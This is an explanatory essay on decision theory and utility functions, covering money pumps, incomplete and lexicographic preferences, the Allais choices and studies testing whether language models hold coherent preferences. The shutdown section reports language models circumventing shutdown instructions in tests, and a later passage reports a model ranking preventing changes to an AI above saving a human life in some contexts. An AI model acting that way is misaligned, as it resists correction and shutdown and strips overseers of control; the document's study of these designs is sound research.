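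Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that this covers the general case. Their theorem drops completeness but keeps transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity. The agent then has a set of utility functions, which may be infinite, such that

the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every function in the set.

The preference is strict if at least one function also gives p a higher value. If the functions in the set differ only in their zero point and unit, preferences are complete and the set reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's single function.

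Aumann showed in 1962 that, under his conditions, a single expected-utility function can give the higher number to whichever option the agent prefers, but it may also give different numbers to options that the agent cannot rank. Setting a late parcel at 0.7 gives the firm such a function. The tunnel scores 0.77, the old coast road 0.78 and the repaired coast road 0.79. This correctly ranks the repaired coast road above the old one, but it also ranks both above the tunnel, and the firm has no such preference. A system that maximises this function never acts against the firm's preferences, but someone reading the function would think the firm preferred both coast roads to the tunnel.

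Using the set of functions avoids inventing preferences, but the set often doesn't single out one option. It can rule out the old coast road when the repaired one is available, but it can't settle the choice between the repaired road and the tunnel. A programmer could have the system pick at random or ask a manager. Wang (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?*, argues that current machine-learning agents cannot identify such choices, whereas people can identify them and resolve them through deliberation.

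#### The pump against incomplete preferences

A system that always ends up choosing something doesn't necessarily have complete preferences, because it might choose arbitrarily between two routes without regarding them as equally good. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) uses small improvements to distinguish this case from indifference. If the system were indifferent, any improvement to one route would make it prefer that route.

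A better argument uses a money pump. The van is booked on the repaired coast road. The broker offers to switch the booking to the tunnel, and then from the tunnel to the old coast road. Neither switch goes against the system's preferences, but if it accepts both, one more parcel in every hundred breaks than if it had kept the original booking.

The system does not have to accept both changes. Thornley proposes a rule that the system will not choose any option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the repaired coast road, it may keep the tunnel but may not take the old coast road. He shows that this rule protects an agent from every money pump used to argue for completeness.

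He also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards. Suppose the rule required the agent to take C when it preferred B, because B was worse than an option A it had turned down. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Everything the agent could still get would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would not have turned A down.

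Gustafsson objects to choices that depend on the past in this way. Once the van has the tunnel booking, the repaired coast road is no longer available, and having turned it down is a sunk cost. Two vans could have tunnel bookings and the same preferences, but one gave up the repaired coast road earlier while the other had the tunnel from the start. Thornley's rule lets only the second van change to the old coast road, although both have the same options.

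If choices cannot depend on the past, Gustafsson can build a pump that the agent cannot avoid. The van is booked on the repaired coast road, and a broker makes up to four offers, stopping once the agent accepts one. He first offers to go away for $1, then for $2. Next he offers the tunnel for free, and finally the tunnel for $1. These sums are too small to make the agent prefer one route to the other.

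The system reasons backwards from the last offer, where it might keep the coast road or pay $1 for the tunnel, since it prefers neither to the other. Gustafsson adds a principle of caution: an agent should not pass up an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and cannot leave it with anything better. The system should therefore take the free tunnel when it can, so at the $2 offer it might either pay or wait for the tunnel. Refusing the $1 offer could thus cost it $2 and could not get it anything it prefers, so it pays $1 for a booking it already had.

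The caution principle is the weak point, because a system that could refuse all four offers has little reason to pay $1 to protect itself from its own later choices. Thornley's rule prevents the danger, because a system that has turned down the tunnel when it was free will not later pay $1 for it.

Gustafsson and Thornley disagree partly because they ask different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires of an agent, while Thornley asks whether we should expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences. Even if it is irrational to care about sunk costs, a designer can still keep a system from losing parcels by programming it to remember what it has turned down. For someone building a system, Thornley's argument is stronger.

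His rule has drawbacks. Anyone predicting the system's choices must know its history as well as its preferences. The rule also needs an exception for surprises. If the van gives up the repaired coast road and the tunnel then unexpectedly closes, the rule forbids the only route left, the old coast road.

Dropping completeness also weakens the case for the other conditions. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity rely on completeness. The money-pump argument against cycles of strict preference does not, so an agent with incomplete preferences still has reason to avoid such cycles.

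### Continuity and absolute priorities

A person might prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, yet refuse any risk of death to get the second candy bar. Gustafsson uses this example to show how preferences can violate continuity, which requires some chance of death at which a gamble between two candy bars and death would be exactly as good as one candy bar.

The person gives survival lexicographic priority over candy. They compare options by the chance of survival and consider candy only to break exact ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No expected-utility function fits these preferences. If death has utility 0 and two candy bars have utility 1, then a gamble that gives two candy bars with probability p and death otherwise has expected utility p. The person prefers one candy bar for certain to every such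 gamble with p below 1, so one candy bar must have a utility of at least 1. But that would make one candy bar at least as good as two, which contradicts the person's preference for two.

A function that only ranked the gambles would also fail if the chance of death and the chance of a second candy bar both varied continuously. As with the firm that always put breakage rates before delivery times, the number line doesn't have room for all the gaps the function would need.

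Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of expected utilities can represent preferences that meet the other three conditions. The agent compares two lotteries by the first utility on the list and uses each later one only if all the earlier ones are tied.

Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as only almost a money pump. Someone who gives survival absolute priority would pay a fixed sum, say $20, to remove any chance of death, so a seller could make that chance as small as he liked and still collect the $20. But the buyer does get a very slightly better chance of survival for the money. Gustafsson accepts that his principle against such payments may be less plausible than the one against paying for what you could have kept for free.

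#### A shutdown instruction above all tasks

We might want some instructions to take absolute priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above every task. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others.) They want a system that never blocks a shutdown someone has ordered, never causes one nobody has ordered, and otherwise does its work. They note that several language models have sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction in tests to finish a task.

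The construction begins with an ordinary utility function that adds a bonus for obeying the instruction to the value of the task. The behavior that earns the bonus has to depend on the instruction, because a fixed bonus for being switched off would encourage the system to switch itself off, and a fixed bonus for staying on would encourage it to resist being switched off.

The bonus also has to exceed the most that the remaining parcels could be worth. If each parcel is worth up to 10, a bonus of 15 makes the system stop when one parcel remains. With two left, ignoring the instruction could be worth 20, so the system would carry on. For k parcels the bonus must be greater than 10k, so no finite bonus is enough if k has no limit. An infinite bonus would make the system obey, but infinity plus 6 equals infinity plus 10, so the system would no longer prefer an on-time parcel to a late one.

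Benavoli and colleagues therefore separate the two numbers. The system compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and uses the total value of the tasks only to break ties. They also prove that if the value of the tasks has a known limit, a large enough finite bonus gives the same ranking of options whose outcomes are certain. The case for giving up continuity is therefore strongest for systems with open-ended work.

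Giving one goal absolute priority becomes a problem when every action carries some risk to that goal. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" first and is asked to drive to fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so the robot might refuse. They think a shutdown instruction avoids much of this trouble, because it is relatively clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. For example, when someone switches off an aeroplane's autopilot, a qualified pilot can take over.

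However, their model makes the problem easier by assuming that each option either obeys the instruction or does not. Many options then tie for best on obedience, and the system can choose among them by their value for the task. A delivery system would more often have to compare probabilities of obeying. If the shutdown signal has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to reach a van in the tunnel and a two-in-a-billion chance on the coast road, the system must choose the tunnel, even if every parcel breaks there.

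The obvious fix is to ignore tiny risks, but this breaks another condition. If the system treats two risks as equal whenever they differ by less than one in a million, small differences can add up to a large one, as they did with the ten-minute delays, and its preferences can form a cycle. Treating every risk below one in a million as zero keeps the ranking transitive but breaks independence, because mixing two options with the same riskier third option can push one of them over the limit and leave the other below it. Small risks also accumulate, so a million independent trips, each with a risk just under the limit, have about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

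*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether obeying a shutdown order needs special treatment. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it tries to evade an order. If its own preferences are over histories detailed enough to include such attempts, they may already favour obeying. The paper acknowledges that this offers little reassurance about agents that care little for human preferences. Even if an agent does care, continuous preferences would give its concern for obedience a finite weight, which a valuable enough task could outweigh.

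### Independence and the Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published choices that seem reasonable to many people but that no expected-utility function fits. In the version below, the payout depends on which of 100 equally likely tickets is drawn.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
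| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because both will probably pay nothing and D has the much larger prize. Set the utility of $0 at 0. Then preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), and so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

Preferring D to C means that

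0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m).

Both cannot be true, whatever the person thinks of a million dollars.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller sums. In the pair like A and B, 82% chose the certain prize, and in the pair like C and D, 83% chose the larger prize, so most of them made both choices. The prizes were hypothetical.

The simplest way to argue that these people are making a mistake is to cover up the last column of the table. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they seem to give no reason to prefer either lottery in a pair. In the remaining columns, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Only one ticket will be drawn, and it is hard to see why the prizes on the other tickets should affect what the person wants from that one.

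Defenders of the Allais choices answer that the last column matters because it determines whether the person has a guarantee to give up. A guarantees that the person won't end up with nothing, and choosing B gives up that guarantee, whereas C offers no such guarantee. A designer could build this into the outcomes by treating "nothing, after passing up a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. The theorem would then apply again, but the designer would have another number to choose freely.

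In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes as they are and changes how the agent averages them. An expected-utility maximiser assigns values and probabilities to outcomes. Buchak argues that a rational agent can also have an attitude to risk, which is how much it cares about the chance of doing better than the worst possible outcome. An average describes what a long run of gambles would bring, but someone who gambles once gets a single prize. Buchak thinks a rational agent may decide for itself how much to give up for a better worst case.

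Formally, the agent starts from the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For prizes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, the value of a lottery is

u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which shrinks small chances of improvement much more than large ones. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the Allais lotteries come out as follows:

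- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

The agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do, and its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Quiggin proposed a formula of this kind in 1982 to describe how people choose, and Buchak claims that choosing this way can be rational.

In the main reply, the agent chooses in stages. Suppose the agent holds lottery A and will first learn only whether the winning ticket is among tickets 1 to 11. If it is, a broker will offer to exchange the certain million for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The agent would accept, because the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the million is worth 1. Holding A with this offer therefore amounts to holding B. Because the agent prefers A to B, it would pay the broker not to make the offer, as long as the fee reduced its utility by less than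 0.0099, even though it could keep the million for free by declining.

An agent with different utilities might prefer the certain million when the broker made the offer. Gustafsson's pump would then use C and D. The agent would start with D, foresee that it would exchange the gamble for the million and so end up with C, and pay to prevent the exchange.

The argument from sequences of choices is stronger for independence than for completeness. Thornley's rule about the past helps an agent with incomplete preferences, and the agent uses it only to choose between options it doesn't rank. An agent that violates independence could likewise decide at the start to refuse the broker's offer. But keeping to that plan would mean acting against a clear preference, because the agent would be turning down a gamble worth 1.65 for a million worth 1.

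The agent can avoid all this by accepting that it will sometimes give something up to limit its own later choices, as a person might do to keep cigarettes out of the house. That may be reasonable for someone who faces a single life-changing gamble. Buchak's defence is less help to a firm that sends a million parcels a year. If the parcels' outcomes are largely independent, the year's total will almost certainly be close to its expected value, so applying her formula to the whole year's deliveries gives nearly the same ranking as expected utility. Applying it to each parcel separately would make the firm accept fewer on-time deliveries in exchange for protection against risk that the number of parcels already provides.

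A firm might also want to drop two conditions at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found departures from both completeness and transitivity in its experimental data. Models that allow both departures are possible in principle, but according to the paper nobody has yet written one in the independence-based form that the standard models share, or tested it against data. The table therefore covers the conditions one at a time.

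| Condition dropped | What replaces the single utility function | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | A number for each pair of options, giving the strength of preference between them | There may be no best option unless the agent can randomise, and a broker can exploit cycles |
| Completeness | A set of utility functions that must all agree before one option beats another | Some choices stay open, and avoiding losses may require a record of the options turned down |
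| Continuity | A list of utility functions in strict order of priority | Any risk to the top priority, however small, outweighs everything below it |
| Independence | One utility function, with a second function that weights the chances of doing better | The agent may pay to avoid an offer that it could simply refuse |

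## Testing whether people and AI systems meet the conditions

The delivery firm can check its own preferences against the four conditions because it can decide what those preferences are. With its customers, or with a language model (a system trained to produce text) that it wants to put in charge of its vans, it can only ask questions and see whether one utility function fits the answers.

### From pairwise choices to a fitted function

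The usual test starts with a list of outcomes and makes the subject choose between two at a time. Neither people nor language models always give the same answer to the same question, so the tester repeats each question and records how often one outcome beats the other. The tester then fits a single function to these frequencies. Many studies use a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and each choice compares two random draws:

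P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies to the left of the point z standard deviations above its mean. If a late parcel has an average of 1, a damaged one has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, then z is about 1.41, and the subject should choose the late parcel about 92% of the time.

The tester fits the function to perhaps 80% of the pairs and uses it to predict the rest. High accuracy on these held-out pairs means that one ranking summarises most of the choices, but there can still be many cycles. For example, a subject might divide 99 outcomes into 33 groups of three and rank the groups consistently, but within each group prefer the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The best single ranking gets one pair wrong in each group, or 33 of the 4,851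 pairs, so it is 99.3% accurate. Yet every outcome belongs to a cycle that a broker could exploit. A tester who sampled sets of three outcomes at random would rarely find a cycle, because only about one set in 4,750 forms one.

Testers therefore add other checks.

| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out pairs | No single ranking summarises the choices well | Whether similar outcomes form cycles |
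| Count cycles in sets of three | Transitivity fails, if chance can't explain the cycles | Cycles in sets the tester did not sample |
| Swap the order of the two options | The answer depends partly on position | Whether it also depends on the wording or the task |
| Compare a lottery's fitted utility with the average for its outcomes | The fitted numbers are not an expected-utility function | Whether the subject acts on its stated choices |

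Completeness is hard to test this way, because a question that accepts only "A" or "B" forces an answer even from a subject with no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports an experiment in which 24 language models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". On questions about stated preferences, they gave one of those neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Continuity is even harder to test, because a tester can try only finitely many options and, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection.

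Held-out accuracy also tests only the order of the outcomes. Thurstone's formula calculates how far apart the outcomes are, but only from how consistently the subject picks one over another. If the subject makes the same choice every time a pair is offered, the answers reveal only the order, so the firm still has to ask about gambles.

### Telling slips from real violations in people

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky tried to produce cycles with five gambles. The first offered a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by one twenty-fourth and cut the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as slices of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win and people might choose the larger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles was obvious, so there people might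 choose the better chance instead. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern, and had each of them choose between the gambles in every pair 20 times.

He concluded that most of the eight students had intransitive preferences. But someone with no preference between two gambles would still pick the first at least 11 times out of 20 about 41% of the time, so a cycle of narrow majorities may arise by chance. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected statistical test, they found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight.

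The result also depends on what the tester counts as transitive. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses three standards. The weakest requires a single ranking that the subject follows at least half the time on every pair. The second raises the threshold to nine times in ten. The third allows the subject to switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive.

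Someone who switches between transitive rankings can appear to have cyclic preferences. Suppose that before each choice they draw one of three rankings with equal probability: xyz, yzx or zxy, each listed from best to worst. They will choose x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each, although every choice followed a transitive ranking. The third standard still rules out some patterns. If someone always chooses x over y and y over z, every ranking they use must put x above z, so they can't choose z over x half the time. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober allowed for switching and found that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences.

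Preference reversals are harder to attribute to chance. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet gave students a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise they lost $1. The second gave them an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise they lost $1.50. The students chose between the bets and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone with a single utility function should ask more for the bet they would choose.

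When 46 students played for real money, they chose the bet that was more likely to win 99 times, but in 69 of those cases (70%) they put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. They chose the bet with the larger prize 174 times and put a higher price on the other bet in only 22 of those cases (13%). Random mistakes could produce this difference only if they were far more common in one direction than the other. Paying the students did not remove the effect, which also appeared in an unpaid group at rates of 56% and 11%.

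It is less clear which condition the students broke. Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the possible causes in 1990 and attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences and most to people overpricing the bet with the large prize. Pricing and choosing gave different rankings, whereas the four conditions assume a single ranking.

### Fitting one function to a language model

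Most current tests of language models follow Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times. To avoid asking about all 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had so far appeared in the fewest comparisons.

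A fitted Thurstone function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes showed cyclic preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, then compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. This is better evidence of expected utility than any accuracy score on sure outcomes, but a small average gap does not guarantee that every pair of lotteries is ranked correctly.

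Models sometimes gave the same letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but in both orders it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as a sign of indifference, and the switch from the car to the money as the sum rose supports this. They therefore average the answers over the two orders, which also made the fitted functions more accurate.

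Later work confirms that one function predicts such choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven newer models on four topics: religions, animal species, countries and policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and topic, held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and was never below 0.889. In a different test, even GPT-3.5 chose consistently when dividing budgets between two goods at varying prices. Andrews reports that its choices averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. He adds that tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding.

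### What happens when the question changes

A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* using outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A series passed if the share of wins never fell as the versions improved.

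On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series passed. Yet a function fitted to the same choices predicted them well. Given one win and one loss from held-out trials, it could tell which was which 91.8% of the time. The models also usually identified the better version of an outcome, picking it in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions.

This test is strict. If A beats B 90% of the time and the improved A beats B 80% of the time, the series fails, even though the model still usually prefers both to B and there is no cycle. This drop does break the third of Wasson's standards, because if every ranking puts the improved A above A, the improved A must beat B at least as often as A does. The result is therefore evidence against the model having one stable set of rankings, but weaker evidence that a broker could exploit it.

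Changing the task also changes models' answers. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices, both as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed overall, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

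The spacing of the utilities was less stable than their order. *Utility Engineering* reported exchange rates between outcomes, including that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues fixed "no change" at zero, so that ratios between utilities would be meaningful, and compared these ratios across the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. A single published exchange rate therefore applies only to the kind of question used to measure it.

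Despite these shifts, the model may still have a utility function within each context. A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what suits the post, and Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate a change in preference from a change in what the model infers the user wants. Either way, the firm should ask its questions in the form the system will encounter at work. Language may matter too. *Utility Engineering* reported strong agreement across seven languages, but in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average.

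Wasson and colleagues found more failures of the conditions in moral choices. They showed five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The 21 possible pairs made up a set, and each model faced 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers took the probability of each answer directly from the model's scores for the answer's first word, so they did not need to estimate it by repeating questions.

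Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking at the half-the-time standard, 8 met the nine-in-ten standard and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets meeting the first standard and 6 the second. The total of 36 is far more than chance would produce, since only about one set in 416 would have fitted a ranking if a coin toss had decided each pair. Most models' answers had some order, but the models seldom followed it consistently.

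Reversing the order of the scenarios also changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second-least bad. A model that mostly picked whichever scenario came first could produce such a reversal.

Averaging hid nearly all of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking and the mixture standards, and all four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages didn't match the ranking from any of the model's 12 sets. *Utility Engineering* averages over two orders, which is a reasonable way to cancel a bias toward one letter. But a good fit to the averages can't show that the model used the fitted ranking to answer any particular question.

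### Testing lotteries, and the effect of extra reasoning

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored models by the share of their decisions that satisfied them. Models scored higher when they could write out their reasoning before answering. When the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned this way, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the sum. Its fitted utility for money was close to a straight line.

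That is consistent with expected utility, but it may be the wrong utility function for the person using the system. Bernoulli's pauper, for example, should not take a risk merely because it pays slightly more on average. The model also strongly preferred a bet with known even odds to one with unknown odds, which conflicts with Savage's theory if nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. When prompted to show mild fear, it never gambled.

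Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning usually helped on their test. It raised the pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, from 54.1% to 74.3% for the middle one and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the largest, but lowered GLM-4.5's rate from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models did not always do better, as the middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest with and without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off in all five models they tested, so their results may understate what those models can do. But Trhlik and colleagues let models reason before choosing, and the task still changed the answers.

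Such tests can use the same name for different conditions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. The paper's "completeness" and "independence" differ from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Completeness here means that the model answers with one of the listed letters, and independence means that adding a third investment does not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. The models often failed this independence test even when the third investment was plainly worse, and moving an option within the list could also change how strongly they favoured it. These effects changed the choice mainly when two investments were nearly tied.

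### Stated choices and actual behaviour

A model might rank one outcome above another and still do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by telling models that if their essay, grant abstract, technical failure report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each prompt had two versions, one naming an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other naming one from the bottom third. A panel of other language models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing which outcome was attached to each.

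Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the models' work was judged better when it was tied to the outcome they preferred 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. When the prompt included a direct appeal for effort, the resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could detect it, but the prospect of an outcome the models had ranked highly did not produce that improvement.

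Preferences may still affect behaviour. Work attached to a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached, so consequences described in a prompt can make a difference. *Utility Engineering* also found that, in answers to open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting to save from a fire is still a stated choice, so a firm that wants to know which road a system will take has to observe the roads it chooses.

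Even a system that passes all these checks and acts on its preferences may have bad ones. Andrews notes that a model can satisfy every condition of subjective expected utility with terrible beliefs and goals. A delivery system that ranked damaged parcels above late ones and late ones above on-time ones could satisfy all four conditions. Buchanan and Foster trained one model toward several preset attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely, but the firm would still have to decide which attitude it wanted.

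## Combining several values by fixed weights

A firm that describes its deliveries by 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million possible outcomes to value. If its utility function is a weighted sum of those features, it needs only 20 weights. Convenience wouldn't justify a weighted sum that led to bad choices. But under fairly mild conditions, if a policy can't be improved on one thing the firm cares about without doing worse on another, it maximises some weighted sum of those things, even if nobody designed it to.

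Suppose the firm scores its deliveries on speed and care, each from 0 to 10, and has three possible policies for its vans. Each number in the table is a policy's expected score, averaged over its possible outcomes.

| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| A: drive flat out | 10 | 0 |
| B: crawl | 0 | 10 |
| D: drive steadily | 7 | 6 |

The firm can also randomise. If it tosses a coin on the first day and follows A or B from then on, its expected scores for speed and care are 5 each. D is better on both.

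A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. A, B and D are all Pareto optimal, and so is any random choice between A and D or between D and B. The scores of these policies make up the Pareto front, which on a graph of speed against care consists of two straight lines, one from A to D and one from D to B.

### Finding weights for a Pareto-optimal policy

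Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, restated a result that Stuart Armstrong had posted earlier. It concerns a set of policies with expected scores v₁ to vₙ on n dimensions. The achievable scores must form a convex set, which means that for any policies p and q, and any t between 0 and 1, some available policy scores tvᵢ(p) + (1 − t)vᵢ(q) on every dimension i. If a policy is Pareto optimal, there are then weights c₁ to cₙ, none negative and not all zero, for which that policy maximises

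c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ.

If the weights could all be zero, every policy would tie and the theorem would be trivial.

Randomising between policies makes the set of achievable expected scores convex. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes a system that draws a random number before it observes anything, uses the number to pick a policy, and never switches. The draw must not affect the world in any other way. If the system follows policy p with probability 0.7 and policy q with probability 0.3, each of its expected scores is 70% of p's plus 30% of q's. Without randomising, a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximise any weighted sum of the scores.

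The proof is easiest to picture for policy D. The achievable scores fill a triangle with corners at A, B and D. The region above and to the right of D, where speed exceeds 7 and care exceeds 6, contains no achievable scores. Since the triangle and this region are convex and do not overlap, a straight line through D separates them. The slope of this line gives the weights.

With more dimensions, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line. Writing c·x for c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, the general proof goes as follows:

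1. Let S be the set of achievable lists of scores, s the list for the Pareto-optimal policy, and Q the set of all lists that are higher than s on every dimension. S and Q are convex. They have no list in common, because a policy with such a list would beat the Pareto-optimal one on everything.
2. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are numbers c₁ to cₙ, not all zero, and a number k such that c·x ≤ k for every x in S and c·y ≥ k for every y in Q.
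3. None of the weights is negative. If c₁ were, we could take a list in Q and raise its first score as far as we liked. The list would stay in Q, but its total would eventually fall below k.
4. Q contains lists as close to s as we like, so c·s ≥ k. But s is also in S, so c·s ≤ k. Therefore c·s = k, and no achievable list has a higher total.

The converse requires every weight to be greater than zero. If a policy maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, no other policy can be better on one dimension and at least as good on the rest, because that policy would have a higher total. This argument fails if a weight is zero. For example, if a new policy were as fast as A but scored 2 for care, the two would tie at 10 with all the weight on speed, so A would maximise the weighted sum without being Pareto optimal.

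In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) claim that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes a weighted sum with weights that may be zero. This claim is slightly too strong for their definition of Pareto optimality. Critch's solo paper avoids the problem by using a looser definition, under which a policy fails to be Pareto optimal only if another is better on every dimension.

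### Weights as exchange rates

Let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on care. A totals 10w, B totals 10(1 − w), and D totals 7w + 6(1 − w), which is 6 + w. D beats A if w is below 2/3 and beats B if w is above 4/11. If the firm picks D, an observer learns only that its weight on speed is between about 0.36 and 0.67. A system that copied the firm's choice of D could use any weight in that range, and might disagree with the firm about a new policy.

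The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two values, which Nisan calls a price. Moving from A to D loses 3 points of speed and gains 6 of care, so a firm that prefers D to A values a point of speed at no more than 2 points of care. Moving from D to B loses 7 points of speed and gains 4 of care, so a firm that prefers to stay at D values a point of speed at no less than 4/7 of a point of care. These are the same bounds as before, since w/(1 − w) is 2 when w is 2/3 and 4/7 when w is 4/11.

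A firm that uses different exchange rates between speed and care in different places could have more of one without having less of the other. Suppose its northern depot turns down a change that would lower speed by 1 point and raise care by 3, while its southern depot accepts one that lowers speed by 1 point and raises care by only 1. If each depot did the opposite, the firm would have the same total speed and 2 more points of care.

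The weights also depend on the units of each scale. With both values marked out of 10 and weighted equally, D scores highest, with 6.5 to 5 for each of the others. If the firm starts marking care out of 100, B scores 100 for care and D scores 60, so under equal weights B now beats D by 50 to 33.5. To keep making its old choices, the firm would have to give each new point of care a tenth of the old weight. "Speed and care matter equally" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed both scales, and nobody can judge a weight of 0.5 in a system's code without knowing what the scales are.

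### How a weighted sum meets the four conditions

If each dimension has its own expected-utility function, a weighted sum of them is another expected-utility function. For two dimensions with utilities u₁ and u₂,

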